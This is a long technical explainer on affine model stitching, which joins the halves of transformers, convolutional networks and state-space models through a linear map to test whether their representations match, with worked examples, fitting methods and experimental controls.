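# Affine stitching between transformers, convolutional networks and state-space models

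## What is an affine stitch, and what does it carry between networks of different design?

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in numbers and outputs other numbers, called its activations for that input. An image classifier starts from pixels and ends with one score per class, and a language model starts from text and ends with one score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training determines what the activations in between mean, and the result is different each time. Two networks that do the same job equally well can have activations that look nothing alike, because nothing in training makes the third number in one network correspond to the third number in the other.

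Model stitching tests how deeply two trained networks differ. The experimenter cuts both networks in the middle and connects the first layers of one (the front model) to the last layers of the other (the back model) through a small converter, the stitch. If the joined network still works, the front model's activations must have contained information that the back model could use once it was converted. In an affine stitch, the converter multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. This can rotate, stretch, shift and mix the coordinates, or discard some of them, but it cannot turn straight lines into curves.

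Most stitching experiments join networks of the same design. It is harder to join networks from different architecture families, which move information between positions in different ways. Transformers use attention, convolutional networks use convolution, and state-space models such as Mamba use a running state. If a single matrix can map activations from one family to another, the data may shape the activations more than the architecture does. The match could also arise simply because the two networks had the same training set and objective.

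### The composition

For an input x, the joined network computes three things in turn:

h_A = front(x)

ĥ_B = M h_A + b

output = back(ĥ_B)

Here h_A is the front model's activation at its cut, M is the matrix and b is the offset. The hat marks an estimate of h_B, the activation the back model would have had at that point if it had processed x from the start. The hope is that h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

The experimenter fits only M and b, keeping all the trained weights on both sides frozen. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, also tried training the later layers afresh on top of the frozen early ones. This could fail to distinguish trained early layers from randomly initialised ones, because the later layers have enough freedom to learn the task from almost anything. For two networks whose vectors are 4,096 numbers long, M and b together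 hold about 16.8 million numbers, which is large for a "small converter" but tiny compared with a language model with seven billion weights.

### How the three families mix positions

The network keeps one vector for each position, which is a token in a text or a patch or grid cell in an image. It alternates between steps that change each vector separately, using the same weights at every position, and steps that mix information across positions. Only the mixing step determines whether the network is a transformer, a convolutional network or a state-space model.

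**Attention.** From each position's vector the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The new vector at position t is a weighted average of values:

y_t = Σ_j α_tj v_j, where α_tj is proportional to exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

The weights α sum to one over j, and d is the length of the key vectors. In a language model, j runs over the current and earlier tokens only. Each weight depends on how well the query at t matches the key at j, so the weights change with the content. To generate text, the model has to keep the keys and values of every past token in memory, and this key-value cache grows with the text.

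**Convolution.** The new vector at grid cell p is a sum over a small neighbourhood:

y_p = Σ_δ W_δ x_(p+δ)

For a 3 × 3 convolution, δ runs over nine offsets, each with its own matrix W_δ. After training, these matrices are constants that depend only on the offset, so the network applies the same filter across the whole image. Distant parts of the image can affect each other only after several layers.

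**State-space recurrence.** The layer carries a state s of fixed size along the sequence and updates it at each step:

s_t = Ā s_(t−1) + B̄ x_t, y_t = C s_t

Ā determines how much old information persists, and new information enters through B̄. If Ā, B̄ and C are constant, the recurrence unrolls into a sum in which an input from n steps ago has weight C Āⁿ B̄. As Gu and Dao (2023) point out in *Mamba*, this is a convolution with a long, one-sided filter. The equivalence doesn't hold for Mamba itself, because B̄, C and the step size that sets the rate of forgetting all depend on the current input. This dependence lets the model keep one token and let another fade.

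The families therefore overlap somewhat. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) writes Mamba's state as a sum over all earlier inputs, each weighted by the product of the decay factors that came after it, and interprets those weights as a hidden form of attention. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) finds a close relation to gated linear attention, but adds that Mamba's gates multiply whereas attention's weights add, which changes how the model learns. A linear fit between Mamba and a transformer would be somewhat less surprising than one between a transformer and a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters.

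RWKV, a recurrent language model that grew out of linear attention, sits next door to the state-space models. In its fourth version each channel keeps two running sums. Leaving out a special weight for the current token, they are:

n_t = e^(−w) n_(t−1) + e^(k_t) v_t

m_t = e^(−w) m_(t−1) + e^(k_t)

The output n_t / m_t is a weighted average of past values, where the keys set the weights and older values count less. Gu and Dao describe this as "the ratio of two SSMs" (state-space models). In RWKV the decay w is constant, whereas in Mamba it depends on the input. A result about RWKV therefore applies to a recurrent network with a fixed-size state, but it may not hold for Mamba.

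### What crosses the stitch

An affine stitch carries only one vector per position from one network to the other. In many networks, this vector is a running total, because residual connections add each block's output to its input: h_new = h_old + block(h_old). This running total is called the residual stream, and a stitch between two blocks converts it.

Suppose a transformer is in front and a recurrent model is behind. The transformer runs its first blocks over a 500-token text and produces 500 vectors. The stitch converts each vector separately, using the same M and b. The recurrent model's first remaining layer starts from an empty state and processes the converted vectors in order, building its state as it goes. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. If the order is reversed, the transformer's layers compute new keys and values from the converted vectors. The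 stitch transfers neither the transformer's cache nor the recurrent model's state, so it doesn't matter that their shapes are incompatible.

Memory use follows the same pattern, since each layer that runs needs its own memory and the layers that were cut away need none. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined RWKV to the transformer Pythia, both with 32 blocks. Each Pythia layer stores 16 KiB of keys and values per token, while each RWKV layer holds a 64 KiB state however long the text is. A joined model that runs five Pythia blocks and then 27 RWKV blocks therefore stores 80 KiB per token for the Pythia blocks, plus a fixed total of about 1,728 KiB for the RWKV blocks.

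The stitch loses any information that the front model holds only in its cache or state and has not yet written into some position's vector. The back model may be able to gather that information again from the converted vectors, but only if its remaining layers gather information in that way.

Stitching gives a different result when the mapped vector is the recurrent state. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) compared small transformers with gated recurrent units, an older kind of recurrent network, on a counting task in which the network sees some number of demonstration tokens and must produce the same number of response tokens. In a gated recurrent unit, the hidden vector holds everything the network carries forward, including the count. Grant swapped mapped information between the hidden vectors of the two kinds of network at single positions, but the behaviour mostly didn't transfer.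 Grant's explanation is that the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so changing one vector has little effect on later steps. The result is much stronger evidence about where the two networks keep the count than about whether their features are linearly related at each position.

### What has to line up first

The stitch converts the vector at position 7 of the front model into a vector for position 7 of the back model, so that position should refer to the same part of the input in both. For text, this means the models need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model has "stitching" as one token and the other has "stitch" and "ing", the vectors don't pair up. Kotama and colleagues chose two models with the same tokenizer, depth and vector length to make stitching easier, and did not study other pairs.

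Images need more work because convolutional networks and vision transformers arrange them differently. A convolutional network holds a grid of vectors, say 16 × 16 cells, and the grid usually shrinks with depth. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained a small one that turns a 32 × 32 image into 64 patch tokens, each covering 4 × 4 pixels. To feed the 16 × 16 grid into it, an experimenter would have to shrink the grid to 8 × 8 and then read it off row by row. (Balogh and Jelasity use bilinear interpolation to resize when two convolutional grids differ in size.) The transformer also has a 65th token, the class token, which stands for the whole image and has no counterpart in the grid. The experimenter has to choose a value for it, such as the average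 of all cells, and the choice can affect the result. Vision versions of Mamba also work on flattened patches and a class token, so they raise the same problem.

A difference in width is less of an obstacle, because M can be a rectangular matrix that maps a vector of length 256 to one of length 192. Going from 192 to 256, the converted vectors fill only part of the wider space. When the networks differ in depth, the researcher has to choose which layers to pair. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) pairs them by relative depth, so each layer of the shallow network is matched with several layers of the deep one.

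Papers on convolutional networks usually call the stitch a 1 × 1 convolution. Keeping only the offset δ = 0 in the convolution formula above and adding a constant gives y_p = W x_p + b, which applies the same affine map at every grid cell. Going from 256 channels to 192 takes 49,344 parameters, whatever the size of the grid. An unrestricted affine map from an 8 × 8 grid of 256 channels to 64 tokens of width 192 would need about 200 million, and it could move information between any two positions. A 1 × 1 convolution can't move information between positions, so it can't repair the layout of the image if the front model has scrambled it. Bansal and colleagues also tried larger stitching filters, up to 9 × 9, between two convolutional networks of the same design, and found that the size hardly mattered. That result may not hold for pairs from different families, where the layouts differ more.

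### Two ways to fit the map

**Direct matching** makes the converted activations resemble the back model's own. Run both networks on the same inputs, collect pairs of vectors (h_A,i , h_B,i), and choose M and b to minimise

Σ_i ‖M h_A,i + b − h_B,i‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second, with its small constant λ, penalises large entries in M, and with it the method is ridge regression. It has an exact solution:

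M = S_BA (S_AA + λI)⁻¹, b = mean(h_B) − M mean(h_A)

S_AA is the sum of products of A's centred activations with themselves, S_BA is the sum of products of B's centred activations with A's, and I is the identity matrix. The calculation uses no labels.

The penalty guards against overfitting, since the matrices are large. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fitted a matrix of about a million entries from 1,000 images for a related problem, predicting how image features change when the image rotates. Plain least squares overfit badly, and ridge regression did much better. Sharing one small map across positions also helps, because each image then supplies many examples. Balogh and Jelasity fit their map without a penalty, using 100 images. With their transformer, these give 6,500 vectors from which to determine 193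 numbers per output coordinate.

**Task-loss fitting** drops the comparison with h_B and trains the stitch on the job itself. It minimises the average of

L(back(M front(x) + b), y)

where y is the right answer and L the usual penalty for wrong ones. There is no exact solution, so the experimenter computes how the loss changes with M and b, through the frozen back model, and improves them step by step. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, use the back model's own output scores as the target instead of the true labels, and report that the choice makes little difference. They also start the training from the least-squares solution, because this gave the most stable results.

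The two methods can give very different results. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together convolutional networks of identical design. On one architecture, ResNet-20, task-loss fitting gave nearly full accuracy, while direct matching did clearly worse and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. One reason is that direct matching prioritizes fitting the back model's activations where they vary most, whether or not the later layers use that variation. Task-loss fitting optimizes only for what the later layers use. But it can also produce activations that the back model would never produce by itself, as long as they lead to the right answer, so a working stitch can be misleading.

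### An example in two dimensions

Suppose both networks have only two numbers at the cut, (a₁, a₂) in A and (z₁, z₂) in B. Suppose also that B's features are A's features rotated by a quarter turn, then stretched by two and shifted by one along the first axis, so z₁ = 1 − 2a₂ and z₂ = a₁. The experimenter doesn't know this rule and has only the activations on nine inputs, for which A's pairs are all the combinations of −1, 0 and 1.

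Three of the nine are enough to work out the map by hand:

| Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The first line gives the offset, b = (1, 0). Increasing a₁ by 1 changes B's pair by (0, 1), which is the first column of M. Increasing a₂ by 1 changes it by (−2, 0), which is the second column. So the rows of M are (0, −2) and (1, 0).

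The ridge formula on all nine inputs gives the same answer multiplied by 6 / (6 + λ). With λ = 0.6, the entries −2 and 1 become −1.82 and 0.91. Kotama and colleagues set λ to a thousandth of the average squared size of the input columns, which is 0.007 here and shrinks the entries by about a tenth of a percent.

For a new input, A's front half might produce (3, 2). The stitch, with no shrinkage, turns this into (1 − 4, 3) = (−3, 3). If B's last layer computes a cat score of z₂ − z₁ and a dog score of z₁ + z₂, the scores are 6 and 0, and the joined network outputs "cat", as B would have. Without the stitch, B's last layer would get the raw pair (3, 2), which carries the same information in the wrong coordinates. It would compute −1 for cat and 5 for dog, and output "dog".

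### Measuring success

For direct matching the usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the back model's activations that the map predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and negative values are worse. Scoring should use different inputs from fitting, or a big matrix will look better than it is.

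A stitch can have a high R² and still lose a feature that B needs. Suppose that z₂ in the toy example is instead |a₁|, the size of a₁ without its sign. A still determines z₂ completely, but no affine map can compute it. The best affine map predicts the average, 2/3, for all nine inputs, so R² for z₂ is 0. But z₁ varies much more than z₂ (the squared deviations are 24 and 2), so R² for the two together is 1 − 2/26, or 0.92, even though the map has lost one of the two features. If B's later layers output "yes" when z₂ is above one half, the joined network outputs "yes" for every input. Conversely, a map may miss a large source of variation that B's later layers don't use, and so have a poor R² but leave the answers intact.

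Retained accuracy measures the joined network as a whole. It is the joined network's accuracy divided by that of an unmodified network, which has to be named. Say the back model alone gets 80% right, the front model alone 90%, and the joined network 72%. The joined network has retained 90% of the back model's accuracy and 80% of the front model's. Balogh and Jelasity divide by the back model's accuracy, as do Csiszárik and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues instead subtract the joined network's accuracy from the back model's and call the difference the stitching penalty, which is 8 points here. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses a stricter standard and counts two models as stitchable only if the joined network matches the back model with a negligible drop.

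Retained accuracy also needs to be compared with chance. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10% of the time, which counts as retaining 12.5% of the accuracy of a model that scores 80%. The joined network that always outputs "yes" is right on six of the nine inputs, a retained accuracy of 67%, even though the stitch carries nothing of z₂ across.

### Where the method came from, and a warning about names

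Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers in 2014 and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Their back model was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, which by itself put the wrong class first on 43% of ImageNet test images. When they replaced its early layers with those of a similar network, without a stitch, the error rose above 99%. With a stitch fitted on the task loss, it was 46% after the fourth convolutional layer and 50% after the fifth. When the front model had been trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the error after the fifth layer rose to 65%, even though both networks were convolutional and similar in structure.

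Bansal and colleagues and Csiszárik and colleagues independently returned to the method in 2021. Csiszárik and colleagues joined convolutional networks of the same architecture that differed in their random starting weights and, in a further test, in their training data. They also repeated the experiment with narrower and wider pairs, and the wider pairs kept more of their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of data, the width, the training time, and whether training used labels. Their experiments joined convolutional networks to convolutional networks and a vision transformer to another vision transformer, and they called stitching across architectures "tricky". Later papers often credit them with having joined different architectures anyway. Pan and colleagues name vision transformers and convolutional networks, and Csiszárik and colleagues mention a transformer joined to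 a residual network.

In newer work, too, "cross-architecture" often means two transformers that differ in size, developer or training. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* studies vision models such as CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which differ in training data and objective, but it describes such models as typically transformers. Kotama and colleagues reviewed earlier work on composing language models and found that the studies either joined two transformers, trained the whole composite afterwards, or used at most one pretrained model. None of this work tests whether an affine map can carry representations between networks that mix positions in different ways. The experiments that do test this cover two families at a time, and nobody seems to have tested all three with the same experimental design.

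## When does a working stitch show that two networks represent things alike?

A joined network can be very accurate even if its two halves have nothing in common except the number of classes. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, nearly all in experiments on networks of the same design. Anyone who joins a transformer to a convolutional network or a recurrent model also has to rule these out before treating high accuracy as evidence of shared features.

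### A perfect stitch between almost any two classifiers

The clearest case concerns the final features, the vector that a classifier computes just before its last linear layer. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, proved that a perfect stitch exists at that point for almost any pair of classifiers. Write the two networks as

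scores_A(x) = C_A f_A(x)

scores_B(x) = C_B f_B(x)

Here f(x) is the vector of final features for image x, and C is a matrix with one row per class. Appending a constant 1 to the features lets C include the offset. With a stitch M from A to B, the joined network outputs C_B M f_A(x).

Suppose that C_B has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the other rows. This is only possible if B has at least as many features as classes. C_B then has a right inverse, C_B⁺ = C_Bᵀ(C_B C_Bᵀ)⁻¹, and multiplying the two gives the identity: C_B C_B⁺ = I. Choose M = C_B⁺ C_A. Then

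C_B M f_A(x) = C_B C_B⁺ C_A f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x)

The joined network gives exactly A's scores for every image, and the derivation does not use f_B. The stitch computes A's scores and then finds a vector for which B's classifier gives the same scores.

A small case shows how little this has to do with B's features. Let A have two features and B three, with two classes, cat and dog:

| Matrix | Cat row | Dog row |
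|---|---|---|
| C_A | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| C_B | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

C_B C_Bᵀ is diagonal with entries 2 and 4, so the rows of C_B⁺ are (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Multiplying by C_A gives M, whose rows are (0.5, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −0.5).

Suppose A's features for an image are (2, 1), which give scores of 4 for cat and 5 for dog. The stitch converts these features into (2, 2, 2.5), and B's classifier computes the same scores from them. But B's own features for this image might be (6, −1, 1), with scores of 5 for cat and 2 for dog. The converted vector is then very different from B's own, and the joined network outputs "dog" where B would have output "cat". Because the first two rows of M are identical, the first two converted features are also equal for every image, whereas B's own first two features can differ freely.

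McNeely-White and colleagues give the extreme example of a hypothetical back model that generates a new random feature vector for every image and passes it to a fixed classifier. Its features are unpredictable and it performs at chance, but M = C_B⁺ C_A still gives a joined network with all of A's accuracy.

The ImageNet classifiers in the study all meet the condition, with 1,000 classes and between 1,024 and 4,320 features. Language models usually don't. They score tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand features, so C_B has more rows than columns and its rows can't all be independent. Unlike linear identifiability, which concerns models that already give the same output probabilities, the theorem allows B's own outputs to be anything.

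Fitting the map without the classifiers avoids this problem. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted the map M by ridge regression from the features f_A to the features f_B on the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, without using labels or the classifiers C_A and C_B. If such a map works, it can only be because the features resemble each other. Ten trained convolutional networks still kept most of their accuracy when joined in pairs this way.

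The experiment also included an untrained network, a large architecture called PNASNet with its random starting weights. With this as the back model, accuracy stayed below the chance level of 0.1%. The stitch from the theorem would have given the front model's full accuracy, up to 83%, so the regression wasn't finding that solution. With the untrained network in front, the joined networks' accuracy was between about 1.8% and 5.5%. This is low but far above chance, because random layers already separate some images from others and a stitch can use that separation. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes stitching from a random network to measure the unwanted learning that the stitch does itself.

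### Stitches between unrelated tasks

The theorem covers only the last layer, but Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that a stitch fitted to the task loss can also work at earlier layers without showing that the two networks represent things alike. They joined convolutional networks of identical design using a 1 × 1 convolution with a normalisation step on either side.

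Their controlled experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. They trained some networks to classify by digit and others by colour. They then fitted stitches on images where each digit had its own colour, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. This follows the usual stitching procedure, in which both networks can do the same task. At every layer where they were joined, the front of a colour network with the back of a digit network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

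One possible explanation is that the colour network passed on information about shape that it didn't use itself. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a front model on plain coloured squares and joined it to a network trained on grey digits. They then fitted and tested the stitch on coloured squares, with each colour standing for one digit class. The joined network got 100% of the squares right at every cut, while the digit network by itself gets 99.0% of digits right.

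They then replaced the front model with synthetic activations. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. These activations could also be stitched into the digit classifier with no loss of accuracy.

Results on larger networks were more mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices for three stitches between ResNet-50 networks, at four of the six cuts tested. The birdsong network classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. In this test it had to sort photographs from ten ImageNet classes into its ten bird categories. The "stylized" network was trained on ImageNet pictures altered so that local texture no longer indicates the class.

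| Front and back | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before last layer | Back model on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Stylized network into ImageNet network | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering. An affine map can send ten points to any ten targets if the points are in general position and the space has at least nine dimensions. If a front model has sorted its inputs into ten tight clusters, the stitch only has to map each cluster to a vector that the back model puts in the right class, and the labels used in fitting specify that class. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell, as this explanation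 predicts. They could also join a digit network to itself and fit the stitch so that the combined network classified every 7 as an 8, every 8 as a 9 and so on. This worked best in the later layers, where classes are usually better separated.

The birdsong and noise experiments are artificial, since no ordinary stitching study assigns photographs to bird species, but they are relevant to any pair of networks that learned the same classes. A convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet both have well-separated classes near the output, so a stitch fitted there with labels should work even if one network relies on texture and the other on shape. Success at an early cut is harder to explain by class separation, since the noise reached only 4.8% there. Even so, early success isn't conclusive, because Smith and colleagues used short training runs without tuning and suspect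 that longer ones might have joined some of the earlier layers too.

### What the fitting method rewards

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found that in small residual networks they could often stitch the output of a late layer into a much earlier one. This is strange if a good stitch means similar activations, because early layers mostly detect general visual patterns and late ones separate the classes.

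Balogh and Jelasity based a test on this oddity. Under a reasonable measure of similarity, each layer of a network should be most similar to itself. If two networks have the same design but were trained from different starting weights, each layer should usually be most similar to its counterpart. They trained ten ResNet-18 convolutional networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched every layer to every other. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the best-scoring layer was the right one.

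| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss fitting, scored by accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

When stitches were fitted to the task loss, three quarters of the transformer layers appeared more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Fitting began from the direct-matching solution, which is the identity map when a layer is stitched to itself. Training therefore moved the stitch away from a perfect solution, so a poor starting point can't explain the result.

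Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the stitch was producing activations unlike any the back model normally has. They trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its usual activations from unusual ones. In most cases the detectors could separate activations from task-loss stitches from the real ones almost perfectly, even though the joined networks were accurate. With direct matching, by contrast, the detectors flagged the converted activations as unusual only when the joined network had low accuracy.

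This is a strong argument for direct matching, although the transformer results weaken it somewhat. Between two vision transformers that differed only in their starting weights, direct matching scored by accuracy picked the right layer 11.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. So when a convolutional network is joined to a transformer, the transformer layer that fits best is only weak evidence of which layers correspond.

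Balogh and Jelasity still find task-loss fitting useful because, if even this permissive method fails, the two layers probably aren't functionally similar. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, since a failure may only mean that training didn't find a map that exists.

### One direction, and information that nobody uses

A stitch from A to B tests only whether A's activations contain what B's later layers use. If A represents everything that B does and much more, the map from A to B would work but the map from B to A would fail. Fitting maps in both directions is an easy precaution.

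Grant raises the subtler problem that a stitch can use directions in activation space that have no effect on the front model's behaviour. A network trained on digits with random background colours may carry the colour in its activations, although its later layers don't use it. A stitch can pass the colour to a back model that does use it, and the joined network then works by relying on information that plays no part in how the front model does its own task.

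A similar gap exists on the receiving side, because the converted vector completely replaces the back model's vector. The stitch therefore needs only one adequate vector for each possible outcome and can leave out all the other variation that the back model's activations normally have. Grant tested this on the gated recurrent units from the counting task, whose hidden vectors hold 128 numbers. A stitch with a rank-2 matrix, which restricted everything it passed on to a plane, gave nearly perfect performance.

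Grant's alternative, Model Alignment Search, gives each network its own matrix, Q_A or Q_B, which rotates and rescales its activations. The rotation is meant to gather everything that affects behaviour into the first k coordinates. The experimenter then takes a vector from each network, replaces the first k rotated coordinates of one with those of the other, rotates back, and lets the receiving network continue:

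h_new = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ]

D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first k places and zeros elsewhere, so the swap leaves the other coordinates of h_B unchanged. Training covers swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. The swaps within a network push irrelevant information out of the first k coordinates, because those coordinates have to work in a vector whose other coordinates come from a different input. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst swap direction. On the counting networks, this method needed about four dimensions, compared with two for the ordinary stitch.

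Grant also used this method to swap hidden vectors between recurrent networks and transformers. The swaps mostly failed, even though the vectors were fairly similar by two standard measures, which compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. At the input embeddings, where each token's vector enters the network, similarity was low by one of these measures, but swaps at every position up to a chosen point transferred the behaviour well.

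For cross-family stitching, this shows that activations can correlate strongly without being interchangeable, or weakly even when they are interchangeable. Grant also notes that Model Alignment Search isn't guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity.

### Which changes each network tolerates

Every classifier treats some different inputs as the same. One network may give identical activations to a picture of a cat and its mirror image, and another to any two pictures with the same texture. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that ordinary stitching can't detect such differences between networks, because the images used to fit the stitch rarely reveal them.

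Suppose that every cat picture in the training set has a red pixel added, and that the front model has learned to detect only the pixel, while the back model has learned to recognise cats. The pixel and the cat always appear together in these images, so a map from "red pixel" to "cat" fits well. It also fits well under direct matching, because near the output both networks' activations vary mainly with the class. An image of random noise with one red pixel would expose the difference, but the data contain no such image.

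Athanasiadis and colleagues generate images of this kind. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the front model's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x:

‖front(x′) − front(x)‖ / ‖front(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. The resulting x′ usually doesn't look like x, although the front model can hardly tell them apart. They fit the stitch on these images, with the back model's own response to x′ as the target, and test it on normal images. If the back model also treats x′ like x, the targets are the same as before and the stitch works. Otherwise the stitch learns the wrong targets and the test exposes it. The method needs the back model's own response in the fitting. Fitted on true labels alone, the stitch would receive nearly the same front activations and exactly the same labels as before, so the new images would make no difference.

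One experiment joined four front models to the same ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: that network itself, one with different starting weights, one first trained without labels, and one trained on images where a coloured pixel gave away the class. With ordinary fitting, whether by direct matching or task loss, all four agreed closely with the back model in the deep layers, even though the pixel network by itself is barely better than chance on unaltered photographs. With the generated images, agreement fell from each front model to the next, in the order listed, and quickly dropped to chance for the pixel network.

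Another experiment used pixel patterns that were absent from both networks' training data. Ordinary stitches, however they were fitted, learned to predict the class from these patterns. Fitting the stitches on the generated images mostly prevented this. The main findings also held for another convolutional design and for vision transformers, but Athanasiadis and colleagues always joined networks of the same architecture.

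Direct matching protects against strange activations, but it doesn't show that two networks respond to the same things in the input. Invariance-aware stitching is better at showing this, and it seems a promising test for pairs from different families. A low score would need careful interpretation, because two copies of the same architecture with different starting weights already score lower than a network joined to itself. Part of any gap between a transformer and a convolutional network would therefore also appear between two transformers. As Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no independent standard of true similarity to check any of these measures against.

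### A high R² and a broken model

Direct matching also has the opposite weakness, since the map can predict the back model's activations well and still produce activations that the back model can't use. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found an extreme case between two transformers of the same series, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They fitted a linear map from layer 8 of the smaller model to layer 16 of the larger one, each about two thirds of the way through. With the larger model's activations scaled to length one as the target, R² was 0.883, and the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.974 (1 would mean the same direction).

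Zhang and Xin then gave both models 396 multi-step reasoning questions, and counted an answer as right if the correct word or phrase appeared anywhere in the output. The larger model alone got 8.8% right. When they replaced its activations with the converted ones, its score fell to 0.3%, about one question.

Part of the problem was that the converted vectors were too short, with an average length of 0.85 against 68.7 for the model's own. Using them as replacements was therefore almost the same as inserting zeros, which also scored 0.3%. But rescaling them to the right length only raised the score to 0.8%. A blend with 30% converted activations scored 4.9%. Adding a very small amount of the converted vector to the model's own activations gave 9.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the unmodified model's score.

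In one of Zhang and Xin's controls, passing the larger model's own activations through the same replacement code gave exactly the original 8.8%, so the software wasn't at fault. In another, using converted activations from the wrong question gave about 0.6%, no worse than using the right ones. Zhang and Xin interpret this shuffled result as evidence that the identity of the question matters, but the replacement seems to have carried almost nothing usable about the question in either case.

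A map that explains 88% of the variance can fail this badly because the remaining 12% may include most of what the later layers use, as in the earlier example where the map lost |a₁|. A high cosine can also overstate similarity, because activations often share a large component that is the same for every token. Kotama and colleagues measured this component in the shared space that their converter creates between RWKV and Pythia. It made up 65% of the vectors' squared length, and removing it lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.965 to 0.901.

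Zhang and Xin's result is limited to one pair of models, one layer and a task that the larger model can hardly do, so there was little performance to preserve. It is good evidence that R² can't replace a test of the joined network, but not that linear stitches between language models generally fail. Kotama and colleagues' affine maps predicted only about half of the variance on new text, but the maps from Pythia into RWKV gave multiple-choice scores within 3.4 points of a more flexible nonlinear converter's.

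### Controls for a claim about two families

These results suggest five controls for an experiment that joins networks of different families:

- **A random network.** Replace the trained front model with an untrained one of the same design and fit the stitch again. Whatever accuracy remains, such as the 5.5% that McNeely-White and colleagues found, comes from the architecture and the stitch. An untrained back model helps to show whether the fitting has found an empty solution like C_B⁺C_A.

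- **Shuffled pairs.** Match each activation in A with the activation in B for a different input. When Kotama and colleagues did this at the evaluation stage, R² fell from 0.56 to −0.59 from RWKV to Pythia, and from 0.59 to −0.61 in the other direction. The converter therefore depended on the correspondence between individual tokens, since a match between overall averages would have survived the shuffle.

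- **Self-reconstruction.** Pass a network's activations through the converter and back into the same network. Kotama and colleagues recovered RWKV's activations from RWKV itself with an R² of only 0.70, and Pythia's from Pythia with 0.71, so much of the error in their cross-family results arises in the converter. With task-loss fitting this control can reveal the opposite problem. Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself and its accuracy went up, which means that the stitch was doing some of the classifying.

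- **Held-out data.** Score the map on inputs that played no part in fitting it. Kotama and colleagues report R² between 0.62 and 0.94 for linear maps scored on the same 22,400 vectors used to fit them. With 4,096 inputs per prediction, plain least squares would reach about 0.18 on pure noise. On new vectors, their affine maps scored 0.49 and 0.54, though for a smaller selection of layers and with rescaled activations.

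- **A same-family pair.** Join two transformers, or two recurrent models, that differ in training about as much as the cross-family pair does, and use the same procedure. Otherwise a loss of accuracy could come from the difference in architecture or simply from joining two separately trained networks. Zhang and Xin's two Pythia models belong to the same family and were still a bad match.

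## Are the final features of convolutional networks and vision transformers linearly related?

The final features of convolutional networks and vision transformers are largely linearly related, at least in networks trained on ImageNet, though the fit is never exact. A linear relation is easiest to test at this stage because most image networks have already reduced the image to a single vector, so the experimenter doesn't have to align a convolutional network's grid with a transformer's patches. The back model contributes only its last linear layer.

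The joined network's scores are C_B(M f_A(x) + b), which is a linear function of A's features. The network therefore can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier on f_A, however good B is.

### Ten convolutional networks

In the first large test, McNeely-White and colleagues joined ten convolutional ImageNet networks in pairs. The networks range from Inception-v1, with 5 million parameters, to NASNet, with 89 million. Some were built by hand, MobileNet-v2 was designed for devices with little computing power, and automated search produced NASNet and PNASNet. These design differences might lead the networks to divide up their feature spaces in different ways.

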